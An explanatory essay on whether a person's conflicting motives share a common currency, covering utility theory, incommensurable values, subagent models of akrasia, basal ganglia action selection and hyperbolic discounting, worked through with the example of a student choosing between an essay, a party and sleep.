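# Do the parts of a human mind share a common currency? Subagents, akrasia and the single utility function

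## What would it mean for a person's motives to share a currency?

Suppose a student has one free evening. She has an essay due in the morning, a friend is giving a party, and she has slept badly all week. She can write, go out or sleep, but has time for only one. Marks, company and rest have no obvious common unit, yet she will end up doing something with the evening. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and biologists have all asked whether choices like hers depend on a single scale, usually called a common currency, that covers all of a person's options or motives.

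Suppose the student decides that the essay is the best use of the evening but goes to the party anyway. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement of what it would be best to do. Under Donald Davidson's 1970 definition, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), she is akratic if she goes to the party intentionally, believes she could stay in and write, and judges that writing would be better, all things considered. She is not akratic if she thinks the party is worse for her marks but better overall. If she persuades herself before going out that the party is best, and regrets it later, she has changed her mind, which Christopher Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, counts only as a weak form of akrasia. Plato's Socrates denied that the strict form ever happens. Davidson was certain that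 it does, though he admitted that nobody could prove it.

The student herself might say that part of her wanted to write and part of her wanted to go out. Subagent models treat such parts as subagents, each with its own goals and its own influence on what the person does. Kaj Sotala, who has written a long series of posts on these models for the online forum LessWrong, allows that subagents may be only different sets of beliefs that one system consults by turns, rather than little people. Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) describes akrasia as disagreement among subagents, each of which makes a bid, meaning the strength with which it pushes for an action. In Sebo's *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014), the akratic person does what she thinks best for "part of me" while acting against what she thinks best for "me". Sebo's account keeps a more comprehensive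 standpoint that belongs to the whole person, whereas Sotala's has no straightforward hierarchy among the parts.

The idea goes back at least to Plato, who argued in the *Republic* that one thing cannot do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object. So when a thirsty man refuses to drink, one part of his soul must urge him to drink and another must forbid it. Plato divided the soul into three parts (reason, spirit and appetite) and told the story of Leontius, who fought his desire to stare at the corpses of executed men, lost, and cursed his own eyes as he ran up to look. Bobonich takes the thirsty man to suggest that for Plato the strongest desire always wins, which would put the desires of all three parts on one scale of strength. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky built a mind out of many small, mindless processes.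 He recalled getting sleepy over a problem and staying awake by imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. In Minsky's terms, an agency for Work had exploited Anger to stop Sleep. Work had to act indirectly because a creature whose Work could switch off Sleep directly would soon wear itself out. Sotala's posts combine Minsky with Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a family of parts, and with neuroscientific models of how the brain selects actions.

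Sotala also thinks that subagents' bids count for more when their concerns are more important at the time, so the contest amounts to an implicit expected utility calculation whose terms evolution and culture have set. If that is right, the student's conflicting parts all serve one utility function, even if she couldn't write it down. Plenty of philosophers would reply that no such function exists, because some of the things people care about have no common scale. It is hard to tell who is right, or even whether the two sides disagree, without exact terms.

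### Preferences, numbers and gambles

Decision theorists start from a comparison: the student finds one option at least as good as another. If she finds the essay at least as good as the party, and not the other way round, she prefers the essay. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists two conditions that turn a heap of such comparisons into a ranking:

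- **Completeness.** For any two options, she finds the one at least as good as the other, or the other at least as good as the one.
- **Transitivity.** If she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C.

A student who prefers the essay to the party, the party to sleep, and sleep to the essay has intransitive preferences. If she would also pay a little for each swap, she could make a series of trades that left her with the option she started with and less money. That would be a dominated strategy, one that leaves her worse off, by her own preferences, than another available to her.

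A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. For a finite set of options, it is a theorem that such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. So if the student has three ways to spend an evening, she has a utility function exactly when her ranking of them has no gaps or loops. The numbers only measure how strongly she pursues each option relative to the others. As the LessWrong reference page *Utility function* points out, somebody who pursues chocolate ice cream is not also after a further thing called utility.

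If the numbers show only the order of her preferences, they are little use for choices that involve chance. Suppose the student ranks sleep lowest, the party next and the essay highest, and we assign them 1, 2 and 4. A coin toss between sleep and the essay then averages 2.5, which is higher than the party's 2. But 1, 3 and 4 show the same order, and with those numbers the toss's average of 2.5 is lower than the party's 3. Her ranking alone doesn't determine which set of numbers to use.

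Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got round this by asking about the gambles themselves. Offer the student a spinner that sends her to her desk with probability *p* and to bed otherwise, and find the *p* at which she is indifferent between the spinner and the party. Suppose it is 0.6. Set the utility of sleep at 0 and that of the essay at 1. If she values a gamble at the average of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, then

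u(party) = 0.6 × u(essay) + 0.4 × u(sleep) = 0.6.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Multiplying every number by 10 and adding 20 gives sleep, party and essay the values 20, 26 and 30, which describe her preferences just as well. In general, if *u* represents her preferences over gambles, so does *a·u + b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and different degrees, but the warmer of two days is the same on both scales. Every such change preserves the proportions between gaps, so the party is three fifths of the way from sleep to the essay on either set of numbers. Ratios between the values themselves can change. The essay is worth five thirds of the party on the original numbers, but only about 1.15 times the party on the new ones.

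This freedom makes it hard to add up several motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point about two people: even if they share every preference, including those over gambles, nothing follows about which of them cares more. The same is true of subagents. Suppose one part of the student cares only about rest and another only about company, and each has its own utility function. The first function still represents the same preferences if it is multiplied by a thousand. So until something settles how the two units compare, it is meaningless to say that the first part gains more from an early night than the second loses. The comparison needs a weight for each motive, meaning how much it counts against another when they conflict. Motives that share a currency have an exchange rate, fixed by their weights, which here is the amount of company the student would give up for an hour's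 rest.

Much also depends on what "prefers" means. Many economists use the word for what a person chooses or is disposed to choose. On that reading, completeness is almost guaranteed, because the student has to do something with her evening and whatever she does counts as her preference. Akrasia is also ruled out, because if she went to the party, she preferred it. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices but can conflict with them. On that reading, akrasia is possible, and there may be options she has never managed to rank against each other.

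### Indifferent, or unable to rank?

Suppose instead that the student compares the essay with the party and finds neither better. She may be indifferent, with the two options at the same point on her scale. Or she may have incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, so that neither is preferred and the two are not equally good. These are very different states, but they look alike from the outside, because in both she hesitates and then does one or the other.

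We can tell them apart by slightly improving one option. Suppose the party now comes with something she would certainly like, such as a free taxi home. If she was indifferent before, she should now prefer the party, because the party with a taxi is better than the party without one, which is as good as the essay, and so by transitivity the party with a taxi is better than the essay. If she still finds neither better, the two were not equally good to begin with. Joseph Raz's well-known example uses the same reasoning. A person must choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither looks better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not look better than the musical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at a version of this argument for preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce published one in 1958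 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

The test rules out exact equality, but philosophers dispute what relation holds instead. The student might have a definite ranking that she has not worked out, in which case a scale exists but she can't read it. Or "better than" may be vague, with borderline cases like those of "bald". Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the test does not distinguish such vagueness from real incomparability. Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. She would say that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity, and that this is still a way of comparing them.

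For a utility function, though, parity is nearly as bad as a plain gap, because any number must be higher than, lower than or equal to another. Vagueness is less serious, since it might leave the student with a blurred scale, or with several sharp ones that fit her about equally well. Ignorance is not a problem. Most decision theorists don't think a gap alone makes her irrational. They follow Richard Jeffrey in asking only that she could fill in her missing preferences without breaking transitivity or any other requirement.

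Incomplete preferences are a fact about a person, while incommensurability, as philosophers usually use the word, is a fact about values themselves. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that the word covers a "jumble of loosely related ideas". Here, values are incommensurable if they can't be compared on any higher common scale. If friendship and achievement are incommensurable, the student's trouble with the essay and the party may not be a failing on her part.

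### Three claims that sound like one

People who agree that there is a common currency may mean different things by it. *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (Spurrett, 2014) compares two often-quoted arguments. The neuroscientists Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats took account of what they gave up by choosing one reward, and they valued a combination of the two at roughly the sum of its parts. Shizgal and Conover concluded that orderly choice requires the animal to represent everything on a single dimension. The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston also called for a common currency, but they wanted one that scientists could use to compare how much different behaviours help or harm an animal's evolutionary success, and it need not exist inside the animal.

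Spurrett calls the rats' kind of scale a proximal currency. It is represented inside the agent, and the agent's choices come about partly through its use. An ultimate currency is a scale that fits the pattern of an agent's behaviour, whether or not anything inside the agent represents it. Ultimate currencies come in two sorts. A subjective one takes its values from the agent's own preferences, as an economist infers them from choices. An evolutionary one takes its values from contributions to fitness, roughly an organism's success in leaving descendants. The evolutionary sort is more demanding, because it requires behaviour to be consistent and also to be consistent in one particular direction. (Biologists normally keep the word "ultimate" for explanations by fitness. Spurrett stretched it on purpose.)

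Applied to a human being, the classification gives three claims:

1. **The choice claim:** the person's choices fit one scale.
2. **The fitness claim:** the person's behaviour serves fitness.
3. **The brain claim:** the person's brain computes one scale and uses it to choose.

Any of these can hold without the others. The student might run her evenings by a checklist. If an essay is due, she writes; if none is due and there is a party, she goes; otherwise she sleeps. Her choices fit one ranking perfectly, so the choice claim is true of her. But she never works out how much anything is worth, and her fitness may suffer badly, since in a heavy term she would hardly sleep.

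Somebody might object that the checklist is itself a ranking stored in her head, but that objection is harder to make about the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, one of Spurrett's examples. It eats nearly any animal matter it meets, including other slugs' eggs, but it does not eat its own while laying them, because it then releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. This behaviour plainly serves fitness, but the slug compares no values. No reward would get it to eat the eggs, so a psychologist or an economist would hardly call this a choice. A conventional chess program, by contrast, has a proximal currency, because it gives each position a number and plays towards the best one it has found, but it does not reproduce and so has no biological fitness to serve.

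People often prefer options that are worse for their fitness, such as sex with contraception. Laboratory animals do the same when they work for sweeteners that contain no nourishment. The brain claim can also be true while the choice claim is false. Suppose the student's brain scores all three options on one scale every evening and picks the highest, but the party's score depends on whether her friend has just phoned. Over a term, her choices might then fit no fixed ranking.

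Whether the choice claim holds for someone also depends on how much consistency it requires. On Monday the student would rather spend Thursday evening on the essay, but on Thursday evening she would rather go to the party, though she has learned nothing new. Economists generally apply a strict standard and call this inconsistent, because other people could exploit it. Many behavioural psychologists apply a looser one. If rewards lose value in inverse proportion to their delay, one formula predicts both of her preferences, so these psychologists would say she seeks reward consistently.

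The claim about the brain requires that the inner values carry information about what the options are worth and that the process of choosing uses this information. It doesn't require a stored value for every possible option, such as one beer or two. In the blog post *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), Spurrett guesses that a brain with a common scale would work out values as options come up, partly by imagining the results.

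Shizgal and Conover inferred a scale in the brain from order in behaviour, but that inference is disputable. The roboticist Rodney Brooks held that intelligent behaviour needs no inner representations, which would undercut it, and many economists think a theory of choice should not be about the brain. The example of the checklist student puts the burden of proof on Shizgal and Conover's side. Orderly choice is some evidence for an inner scale, but to establish one they would have to show that no simpler mechanism could produce the same order, or find the scale in the brain.

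## How do subagent models explain acting against one's own judgement?

People drop some bad habits as soon as somebody points them out. A man who learns that he could finish his chores faster in a different order will probably change the order. The student who goes to the party against her own judgement is harder to understand, because she already knows about the better plan and still doesn't follow it. Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* starts from this contrast. It roughly defines behaviour as coherent if a person who becomes aware of a better strategy for reaching their goals switches to it. A theory of subagents then has to explain why a collection of parts usually manages the switch but sometimes can't.

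### Planners, protectors and habits

In Sotala's model, one subagent, the default planner, looks for the best thing to do and does it. Other subagents, called protectors after the term in Internal Family Systems, keep the person out of situations that were once catastrophic, and any of them can override the planner. The planner has no direct access to a protector's goals, so the override can feel like a baffling failure to act. But if the planner's idea really would bring back the old danger, blocking it is the better strategy for the person as a whole.

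Sotala illustrates this with an imaginary man called Eric. As a child, Eric learns that disagreeing is unsafe, and he develops a protector that makes him agree to whatever anyone asks. This works well enough at home. As an adult, he agrees to so much that he has no time left for himself, but refusing still feels dangerous, so the first protector stays and a second one forms, which keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. He can't avoid everybody, though, and eventually a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed. He still says yes and means it, but now he has a socially acceptable excuse for not delivering. After a while, people stop asking him to do anything important.

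Each new protector limits the damage done by the earlier ones without replacing them. Sotala thinks most people have a moderate number of protectors and get by, because the planner learns to work around them. People fare worse if they are punished for almost any mistake, or if their circumstances change so much that the old protectors no longer fit. One protector then sets off another until there is hardly any room for planning. The remedy in Internal Family Systems is to return to the memory that gave rise to a protector. If Eric comes to see that refusing no longer brings punishment, the protector can relax.

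Eric illustrates the model but is weak evidence for it, because one could invent a similar history for almost any failing. Not all akrasia looks like self-protection, either. Sotala's other example is the habit of checking a phone when bored. Boredom is the cue, looking at the phone is the behaviour, and something interesting on the screen is the reward. Sotala thinks the older habit of letting the mind wander was more valuable, because it produced ideas and motivation. But each look at the phone is satisfying enough to strengthen the habit, and the urge grows until it is too strong to resist. Sotala also treats the neural pattern behind this habit as a subagent, though it only responds to one sensation with one intention, and admits that this is a drastic simplification.

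### How one action wins

Sotala draws on research on the basal ganglia to explain what settles these conflicts. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, begin with a simplified animal that can feed, drink or flee, but only one at a time. Each behaviour has a salience, or urgency, that depends on things outside the animal, such as food in view, and inside it, such as low energy reserves. The most salient behaviour should take complete control, because an animal that tries to feed and flee at once does neither well.

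On their proposal, the basal ganglia hold all the competing systems back by default. Each system sends a signal there along with its command to the muscles. Circuits in the basal ganglia pick out the strongest signal and release the brake on that system alone, while the brake on the others stays on or tightens. Sotala calls these signals bids. Imagine a diner in Jurassic Park whose eating system has been winning, and so keeping the threat system quiet, when two velociraptors charge in through the window. The threat system's bid shoots up, inhibition shifts to the eating system, and the diner runs. (It doesn't help. Velociraptors are faster.)

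There is evidence for such a brake. Redgrave and colleagues cite experiments in which drugs kept part of it switched off, and the rats then seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and trying to bite it. People can have the opposite trouble. In *The Hungry Brain*, which the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes in *Guyenet On Motivation*, Stephan Guyenet describes a former miner called Jim who would sit or stand still unless somebody prompted him. He sometimes went on lifting his spoon to his mouth for two minutes after his plate was empty. Researchers attribute this condition to basal ganglia that no longer respond to bids. It is less certain that the basal ganglia themselves pick a single winner. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* calls this a central question in the field and favours the view that they strengthen or weaken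 many actions at once, with the final selection happening further downstream.

In this model, Sotala's phone habit is a contest between bids. Suppose the plan is to respond to boredom by smiling and attending to pleasant sensations in the body. At first the old habit's bid is so strong that the person takes out the phone before any other system reacts, which is why some behaviour-change programmes spend several weeks only on noticing the urge. Once the person notices the urge in time, goal-directed systems can bid for the new response. If that response feels better than using the phone, reinforcement strengthens the new habit's bid until it wins without help from those systems.

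Some conditions favour habits over goal-directed control. Practice, predictable tasks and stress all do, according to research that Sotala quotes, whereas a pedestrian stepping into the road brings a driver's goal-directed control straight back. One theory in that research hands control to whichever system currently makes the more accurate predictions. That would help to explain the student's evening. She has enjoyed nearly every party she has been to, while the essay's rewards are remote and she has mostly other people's word for them. (Rewards that lose value steeply with delay might also explain her lapse, without any subagents.)

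Sotala concludes that people can change their behaviour under three conditions. The mind as a whole must consider it probable enough that the new behaviour is better. No heavily weighted subagent, such as a protector, can be confident that the new behaviour is bad. And the person must have enough slack in their life to try it. When change fails, some subsystems favour it while others remain unconvinced, and Sotala identifies akrasia with this disagreement.

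In Sotala's model, the student's judgement that writing would be better belongs to the planner, while the judgement of the whole system is whichever one prevails. The system as a whole therefore never acts against its own judgement, which is surprisingly close to Socrates' view. The student is akratic only if we count the planner's view as hers, and nothing in the model explains why we should. The explanation may also be circular. If the only sign that her mind as a whole was unconvinced is that she went to the party, then citing her unconvinced mind doesn't explain why she went.

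### Why can't the planner give orders?

The planner can't simply switch a habit off, and Minsky used evolution to explain why no part of the mind has such power. If Work could turn on Anger whenever anger was useful, we would be fighting all the time, and a species whose members could turn off hunger or pain would soon die out. "Directness is too dangerous," he wrote. On his account, evolution must have removed the direct connections, so the parts have to influence one another indirectly. For example, people can't make themselves angry by deciding to, but they can imagine something infuriating. We also try to bribe ourselves, say with a free afternoon for finishing a project. This fails about as often as it does with other people, since we break our bargains and then have to offer ourselves more.

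On this view, akrasia is a side effect of a safety feature that stops the planner from overruling other subagents. The argument is plausible for hunger and pain, but it is only about what would have gone wrong without this feature. It doesn't rule out a compromise, such as a planner that could overrule sleepiness one evening a week.

Minsky's example also fits awkwardly into Sotala's model. Sotala holds that imagining a good result brings in extra bids only to the extent that the mind finds the result plausible. But Minsky knew that Professor Challenger had never been interested in problems of that sort. The fantasy still kept Minsky working for a while, though it did nothing to make the work more valuable. If such a fantasy can strengthen a bid, its strength is an unreliable measure of what an action is worth.

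### From bids to expected utility

That matters because Sotala wants more from the bids than an explanation of akrasia. The claim that they amount to an implicit expected utility calculation has four steps, and they need separate support:

1. The strength of a subsystem's bid reflects the probability it gives to an action being the most beneficial one.
2. Other mechanisms give each bid a weight, according to how important that subsystem's concern is in the situation.
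3. Choosing by weighted bids is therefore something like weighting probabilities by utilities.
4. Evolution and culture have chosen the weights in a way that maximises genetic fitness on average.

The selection model gives little support to the first step. In Redgrave and colleagues' model, salience means urgency, and hunger can make feeding more urgent without making anything more probable.

Most of the work falls to the weights. Suppose Company, the student's subagent for seeing friends, has a weight of 2, and Marks, her subagent for academic success, has a weight of 3. If Company gives the party a probability *p* of being best and Marks gives the essay a probability *q*, the party wins when

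2*p* > 3*q*, or *p*/*q* > 1.5.

If the 1.5 stays fixed, it is an exchange rate, and anyone who worked it out in October could use it to predict her choices in November. But Sotala's weights depend on the situation. Often a single utility function can accommodate this. A velociraptor at the window raises the stakes of staying at the table, and any sensible utility function would include that. If Company's weight doubles whenever music comes in from next door, however, no single utility function covers the whole term, as with the phone call that changed the party's score, even though each choice looks like an expected utility calculation. And if a theorist may pick new weights for every evening, the claim is compatible with anything the student does.

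An expected utility is also a sum, but a contest between bids need not add them up. Suppose that, after weighting, Marks bids 6 for the essay, Company bids 5 for the party and a fondness for dancing bids 3 for it too. If the strongest single bid wins, the student writes her essay. If bids for the same action add up, the party wins by 8 to 6. In Guyenet's description of the lamprey, a primitive fish, each brain region bids for its own behaviour and the strongest bid wins. In Sotala's account, several systems can support or oppose the same action, which suggests that bids are added. Only addition resembles expected utility. Shizgal and Conover found that rats valued a combined reward at roughly the sum of its parts, which supports addition, at least in rats.

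The fourth step is about where the weights came from, and it can be false without affecting the other three. Whether the student has a utility function depends on whether the weights are stable, not on whether natural selection produced them.

### Does one body need one scale?

One argument for a common currency seems to make these details unnecessary. A person has only one body, which can't perform two incompatible actions at once. Something must determine which action it performs, and that requires comparing the motives on a single scale. Spurrett calls this the "final common path" argument and traces it back at least to the physiologist Charles Sherrington. The path is the last stretch of nerve and muscle, which every movement has to use.

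Even the premise about one body needs qualifying. Redgrave and colleagues observe that most of us can walk and chew gum at the same time. Different muscles can serve different motives at once, so there may be many small contests, with some higher control to prevent bad combinations such as walking forwards while looking backwards. But the student can't be both at her desk and at the party, so we can grant the premise for her evening.

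A fixed order of priority would also settle which of her motives wins, without anything comparing them. In the robots that Rodney Brooks designed, higher layers of control can suppress lower ones, but the lower ones can't interrupt the higher ones. The egg-laying sea slug's hormone stops it from eating in the same way. Redgrave and colleagues think selection in adult vertebrates is more flexible than this, and they note that the right order of priority becomes hard to work out as a robot grows more complex. Fixed priorities are therefore unlikely to fully explain how people choose between motives, but they do show that selection doesn't require a common scale.

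Even if the strength of the motives decides what a person does, the person may not have a single utility function. A utility function needs an exchange rate between motives that holds from one conflict to the next. In a tug-of-war, both teams' forces can be measured in the same units at every moment, but their ratio can change by the next contest, depending on who turns up, who is tired and which end of the field is muddy.

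In some networks, the behaviours can't be ranked by which one wins. Redgrave and colleagues describe a design in which every system inhibits every other, with links of different strengths. Suppose feeding, drinking and grooming each receive an input of 1, and a system's activity is its input minus the inhibition from its rival, with a minimum of zero. Feeding inhibits drinking by twice feeding's own activity, while drinking inhibits feeding by only half of drinking's own. At full activity, feeding silences drinking completely. Even if drinking starts at full activity, it only reduces feeding to a half, which is still enough to cancel drinking's input. If drinking has the same advantage over grooming, and grooming over feeding, then every pair has a clear winner, but feeding beats drinking, drinking beats grooming and grooming beats feeding, so there is no way to give each behaviour a number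 such that the higher number always wins.

Redgrave and colleagues doubt that systems spread across the whole brain compete by inhibiting one another, because that would take too much wiring. With *n* systems, mutual inhibition needs *n*(*n* − 1) connections, so ten systems need 90 and an eleventh adds 20 more. A central selector needs only 2*n*, so ten systems need 20 and an eleventh adds two. The selector must also compare the salience of all the competitors in what they call "some common currency". If each system sends the selector one number, and that number doesn't depend on which rival it faces, then at any given moment the systems can't beat one another in a circle.

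This argument is much better than the bare appeal to one body, but it makes an internal scale likely, not necessary. The neural evidence was tentative too. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the pattern of firing across a population of neurons might carry the content of a command, and the overall intensity of firing might carry its salience. In support, they cite recordings from monkey motor cortex in which the size of the combined signal affected when the animal moved, but not where. Their later simulation, *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001), encodes the tendency to select each action as a single number from the outset. Because it assumes a single scale, the simulation can show that such a selector would work, but not that brains have one.

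Salience can also behave differently from value. An animal that is about as hungry as it is thirsty might take a bite, become slightly less hungry than thirsty, take a sip, and keep switching back and forth. To prevent this, the model boosts whichever behaviour is already under way. If hunger is 5, thirst is 5.5 and the boost is 1, an animal that is already eating keeps eating (6 to 5.5), while one that is already drinking keeps drinking (6.5 to 5), even though their needs are identical. An economist could make these choices consistent by counting each switch as a loss, but only if the boost matches what the animal really loses by switching.

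*Need there be a common currency for decision-making?* (Spurrett 2009) examines the argument that options must share a scale to compete at all, and concludes that a strong form of it fails. The 2014 paper describes a more modest version, in which a bottleneck in control makes it more likely that a unified representation of value plays some role. The tug-of-war and the circular network do not refute that version.

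### Evidence instead of bids

In *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* (2021), Alexander describes the competition another way, treating the inputs to the basal ganglia as evidence. One input is a prior, or starting assumption, in favour of staying still. Another comes from a learning process that favours whatever has brought the most reward in the past, and a third from conscious reasoning about the right thing to do. The basal ganglia weigh this evidence as the brain weighs ambiguous sights and sounds, arrive at a hypothesis about the most valuable thing to do next, and start doing it. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, represents the amount of evidence.

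To combine evidence by Bayes' rule, we start with the odds on a hypothesis and multiply them by a factor for each independent piece of evidence. Suppose the student's past rewards put the odds on the essay, against the party, at 1 to 4. Her good reasons for writing triple the odds to 3 to 4, so she still goes out. If her tutor then threatens to fail her, and that doubles the odds to 6 to 4, she stays in. This lets Alexander explain why sound reasons often have no effect on behaviour while overwhelming ones do. His example is alcoholics who know they should stop, but manage it only after they "hit bottom".

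He also draws support from the effects of drugs. Stimulants increase dopamine in the frontal cortex and make people surer of their beliefs and better at getting homework done. Antipsychotics reduce dopamine, and at doses higher than doctors now use, they could leave patients motionless in a chair. But these effects don't favour evidence over bids as the explanation, because Guyenet explains similar ones by supposing that dopamine makes the basal ganglia more sensitive to bids.

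Alexander also complains that reconciling subagents works much better in therapy books than in real life, and he wonders what childhood trauma could have made his own subagents so averse to washing dishes. That is a fair question for anyone who explains all akrasia by protectors, but Sotala can explain this aversion as habit.

Sotala replied that the two models might not differ in substance, since bids already reflected probabilities and dopamine could easily represent their strength. In Sotala's view, Alexander had left utility implicit. If the region that makes a lamprey flee has evidence that fleeing is the best thing to do right now, then something also seems to be calculating what is best. Sotala is right, because the evidence in Alexander's account is about which action has the highest value. Alexander therefore assumes that actions have values on one scale, which is what Sotala was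 trying to derive from the bids.

Alexander's model needs weights too. He suggests that reason doesn't automatically win, both because evolution set the balance when animals were less intelligent and because reasoning still leads people astray, as when it persuades them to become celibate monks of a false religion. Elsewhere, in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, he says the winner depends partly on past reinforcement and partly on hard-coded rules. A hard-coded rule could work without any scale, as the sea slug's hormone does.

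### Are the parts agents?

PJ Eby, who helps clients change unwanted habits and has argued with Sotala on LessWrong, thinks it is a mistake to talk about subagents at all. Eby argues that dividing an agent into smaller agents explains nothing, because the parts are no simpler than the person, and that rules and triggers are enough. Everyone has had experiences too painful to face again, and anything that keeps them out of mind gets reinforced, whether it is denial, distraction or a grand plan to become perfect. This accounts for much of the behaviour that subagent models attribute to protectors. Eby also points out that a critical inner voice often loses its power if the person replays the same words in a squeaky tone. This would be odd if the voice belonged to an agent that wanted to criticise, but not if the sound was part of a trigger.

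Eby also complains that talk of agents misleads the people it is supposed to help, who start to see parts of themselves as enemies, or themselves as victims. Someone who blames a part of herself for wanting to surf the internet can feel superior to that part and go on surfing.

Sotala answers that an agent needs only some goals, some model of the world and some way of picking actions, so even a thermostat qualifies. We can describe a thermostat as following a rule or as trying to keep a room at 20 degrees, and both descriptions give the same predictions. The second is useful when it makes complicated interactions easier to follow. For example, a robot might be able to bake cookies, daydream or poke a hot stove. Its "cook" subagent votes for cookies, its "masochist" votes for the stove, and its "safety" subagent cares only about avoiding the stove. Because "cook" also votes for cookies, "safety"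 keeps the robot off the stove more reliably by voting for cookies than by voting for daydreaming, and reinforcement gradually teaches it to do so. Saying that "safety" and "cook" have formed an alliance is a shorter way to describe this.

Sotala added that reinforcement alone wouldn't lead us to expect someone to dread losing social standing and yet keep doing things that lose it. Eby thought it would, because reinforcement depends on timing and context. Immediate relief can strengthen a behaviour whose harms come later, and nothing checks the results for overall consistency.

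Success in therapy wouldn't decide between them. Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Others Within Us* presents Internal Family Systems as the latest fashionable therapy to do well in its "first few small studies". Even large trials would show only whether patients got better. Eby expects some patients to improve, because treating a "part" with compassion can incidentally change the memory behind an automatic response.

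Eby's objection succeeds against any claim that the brain contains a separate agent for each conflict, but Sotala hardly makes that claim. Sotala has written that many of the examples could just as well be described as a single agent with conflicting beliefs, and it is unclear how to test whether subagents are distinct systems or one kind of program working on contradictory goals. But if either description fits, the student's inner conflict is poor evidence that she lacks a single utility function. Eby's alternative doesn't imply that she has one either, since if nothing reconciles the rules she learned in different situations, she could trade company against marks at a different rate in each.

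## Can a person be in conflict while using only one currency?

Sotala attributes the student's conflict to subagents with different goals, and Eby attributes it to unreconciled rules. But she could be in conflict even if all her motives had the same goal. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), the psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that all options compete in a single marketplace whose currency is reward, and that people come into conflict with themselves because of how they value delayed rewards.

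Ainslie takes reward to be whatever inclines a person to choose an expected outcome. That makes it almost true by definition that all motives share a currency, so most of the theory's substantive claims are about delay.

### One scale, two rankings

Ainslie's formula for the present value of a delayed reward is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay and k measures impatience. This is hyperbolic discounting, so called because the graph of V against D is a hyperbola. Suppose the party is on Thursday evening and is worth 3 to the student at the time. If she writes her essay instead, she gets a good mark the following Monday, worth 10. Let k be 1 per day. On Thursday evening the party is worth 3 and the mark, four days off, is worth 10 / (1 + 4) = 2, so she goes out. Three days earlier the party was worth 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75 and the mark 10 /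 (1 + 7) = 1.25, so she was planning to write.

Economists have traditionally assumed exponential discounting instead, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value for every day of waiting. The formula is V = A × δ^D, where δ is the fraction that survives each day. With δ at 0.7, the student's week looks like this:

| Evening | Party (hyperbolic) | Essay (hyperbolic) | Party (exponential) | Essay (exponential) |
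|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| Tuesday | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Wednesday | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.10 | 1.68 |
| Thursday | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.40 |

On the exponential figures, the essay is worth about 80% as much as the party every evening. A more patient student, with δ at 0.8, would prefer the essay every evening, so she wouldn't switch either. The ratio of the essay's value to the party's is (10/3) × δ⁴, which doesn't depend on how many days are left before the party. As Cheung (2024) explains, the passing of time alone never changes an exponential discounter's preferences.

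A hyperbolic discounter's preferences can change because the first days of delay reduce a reward's value the most. On Thursday, the mark's extra four days of delay cut its value to a fifth. On Monday, when both rewards are at least three days off, the same four days only halve it. She starts to prefer the party about 17 hours before it begins.

So the student always compares both options on one scale and takes the one with the higher value, but her ranking of them changes during the week. She may also see the reversal coming and try to prevent it, for example by giving away her ticket on Tuesday. Ainslie cites experiments in which pigeons pecked a key just to avoid a later choice between a small immediate meal and a larger delayed one.

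### Do preferences really reverse?

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six pigeons a choice of two keys. Pecking the green key brought two seconds of access to food after a delay of D seconds. Pecking the white key brought four seconds of access, after a delay four seconds longer. Every trial lasted a minute, so choosing the small meal didn't bring the next trial sooner. When D was 0.01 seconds, all six birds preferred the small meal. At longer delays, up to 12 seconds, all six switched to the large one. When D returned to 0.01 seconds, four birds switched back, but the other two kept choosing the large meal.

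Most people reverse their preferences too, at least in some experiments. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein offered 36 people choices between delayed rewards. As both delays got shorter, 34 of them switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one.

These results count against a single exponential curve, but they don't establish that the curve is hyperbolic. Many studies have found that people discount small rewards more steeply than large ones, and exponential discounting with two rates can also produce reversals. If the party keeps 0.6 of its value for each day of waiting and the mark keeps 0.7, the essay is worth more on Monday, by 0.82 to 0.65, and the party is worth more on Thursday, by 3 to 2.4.

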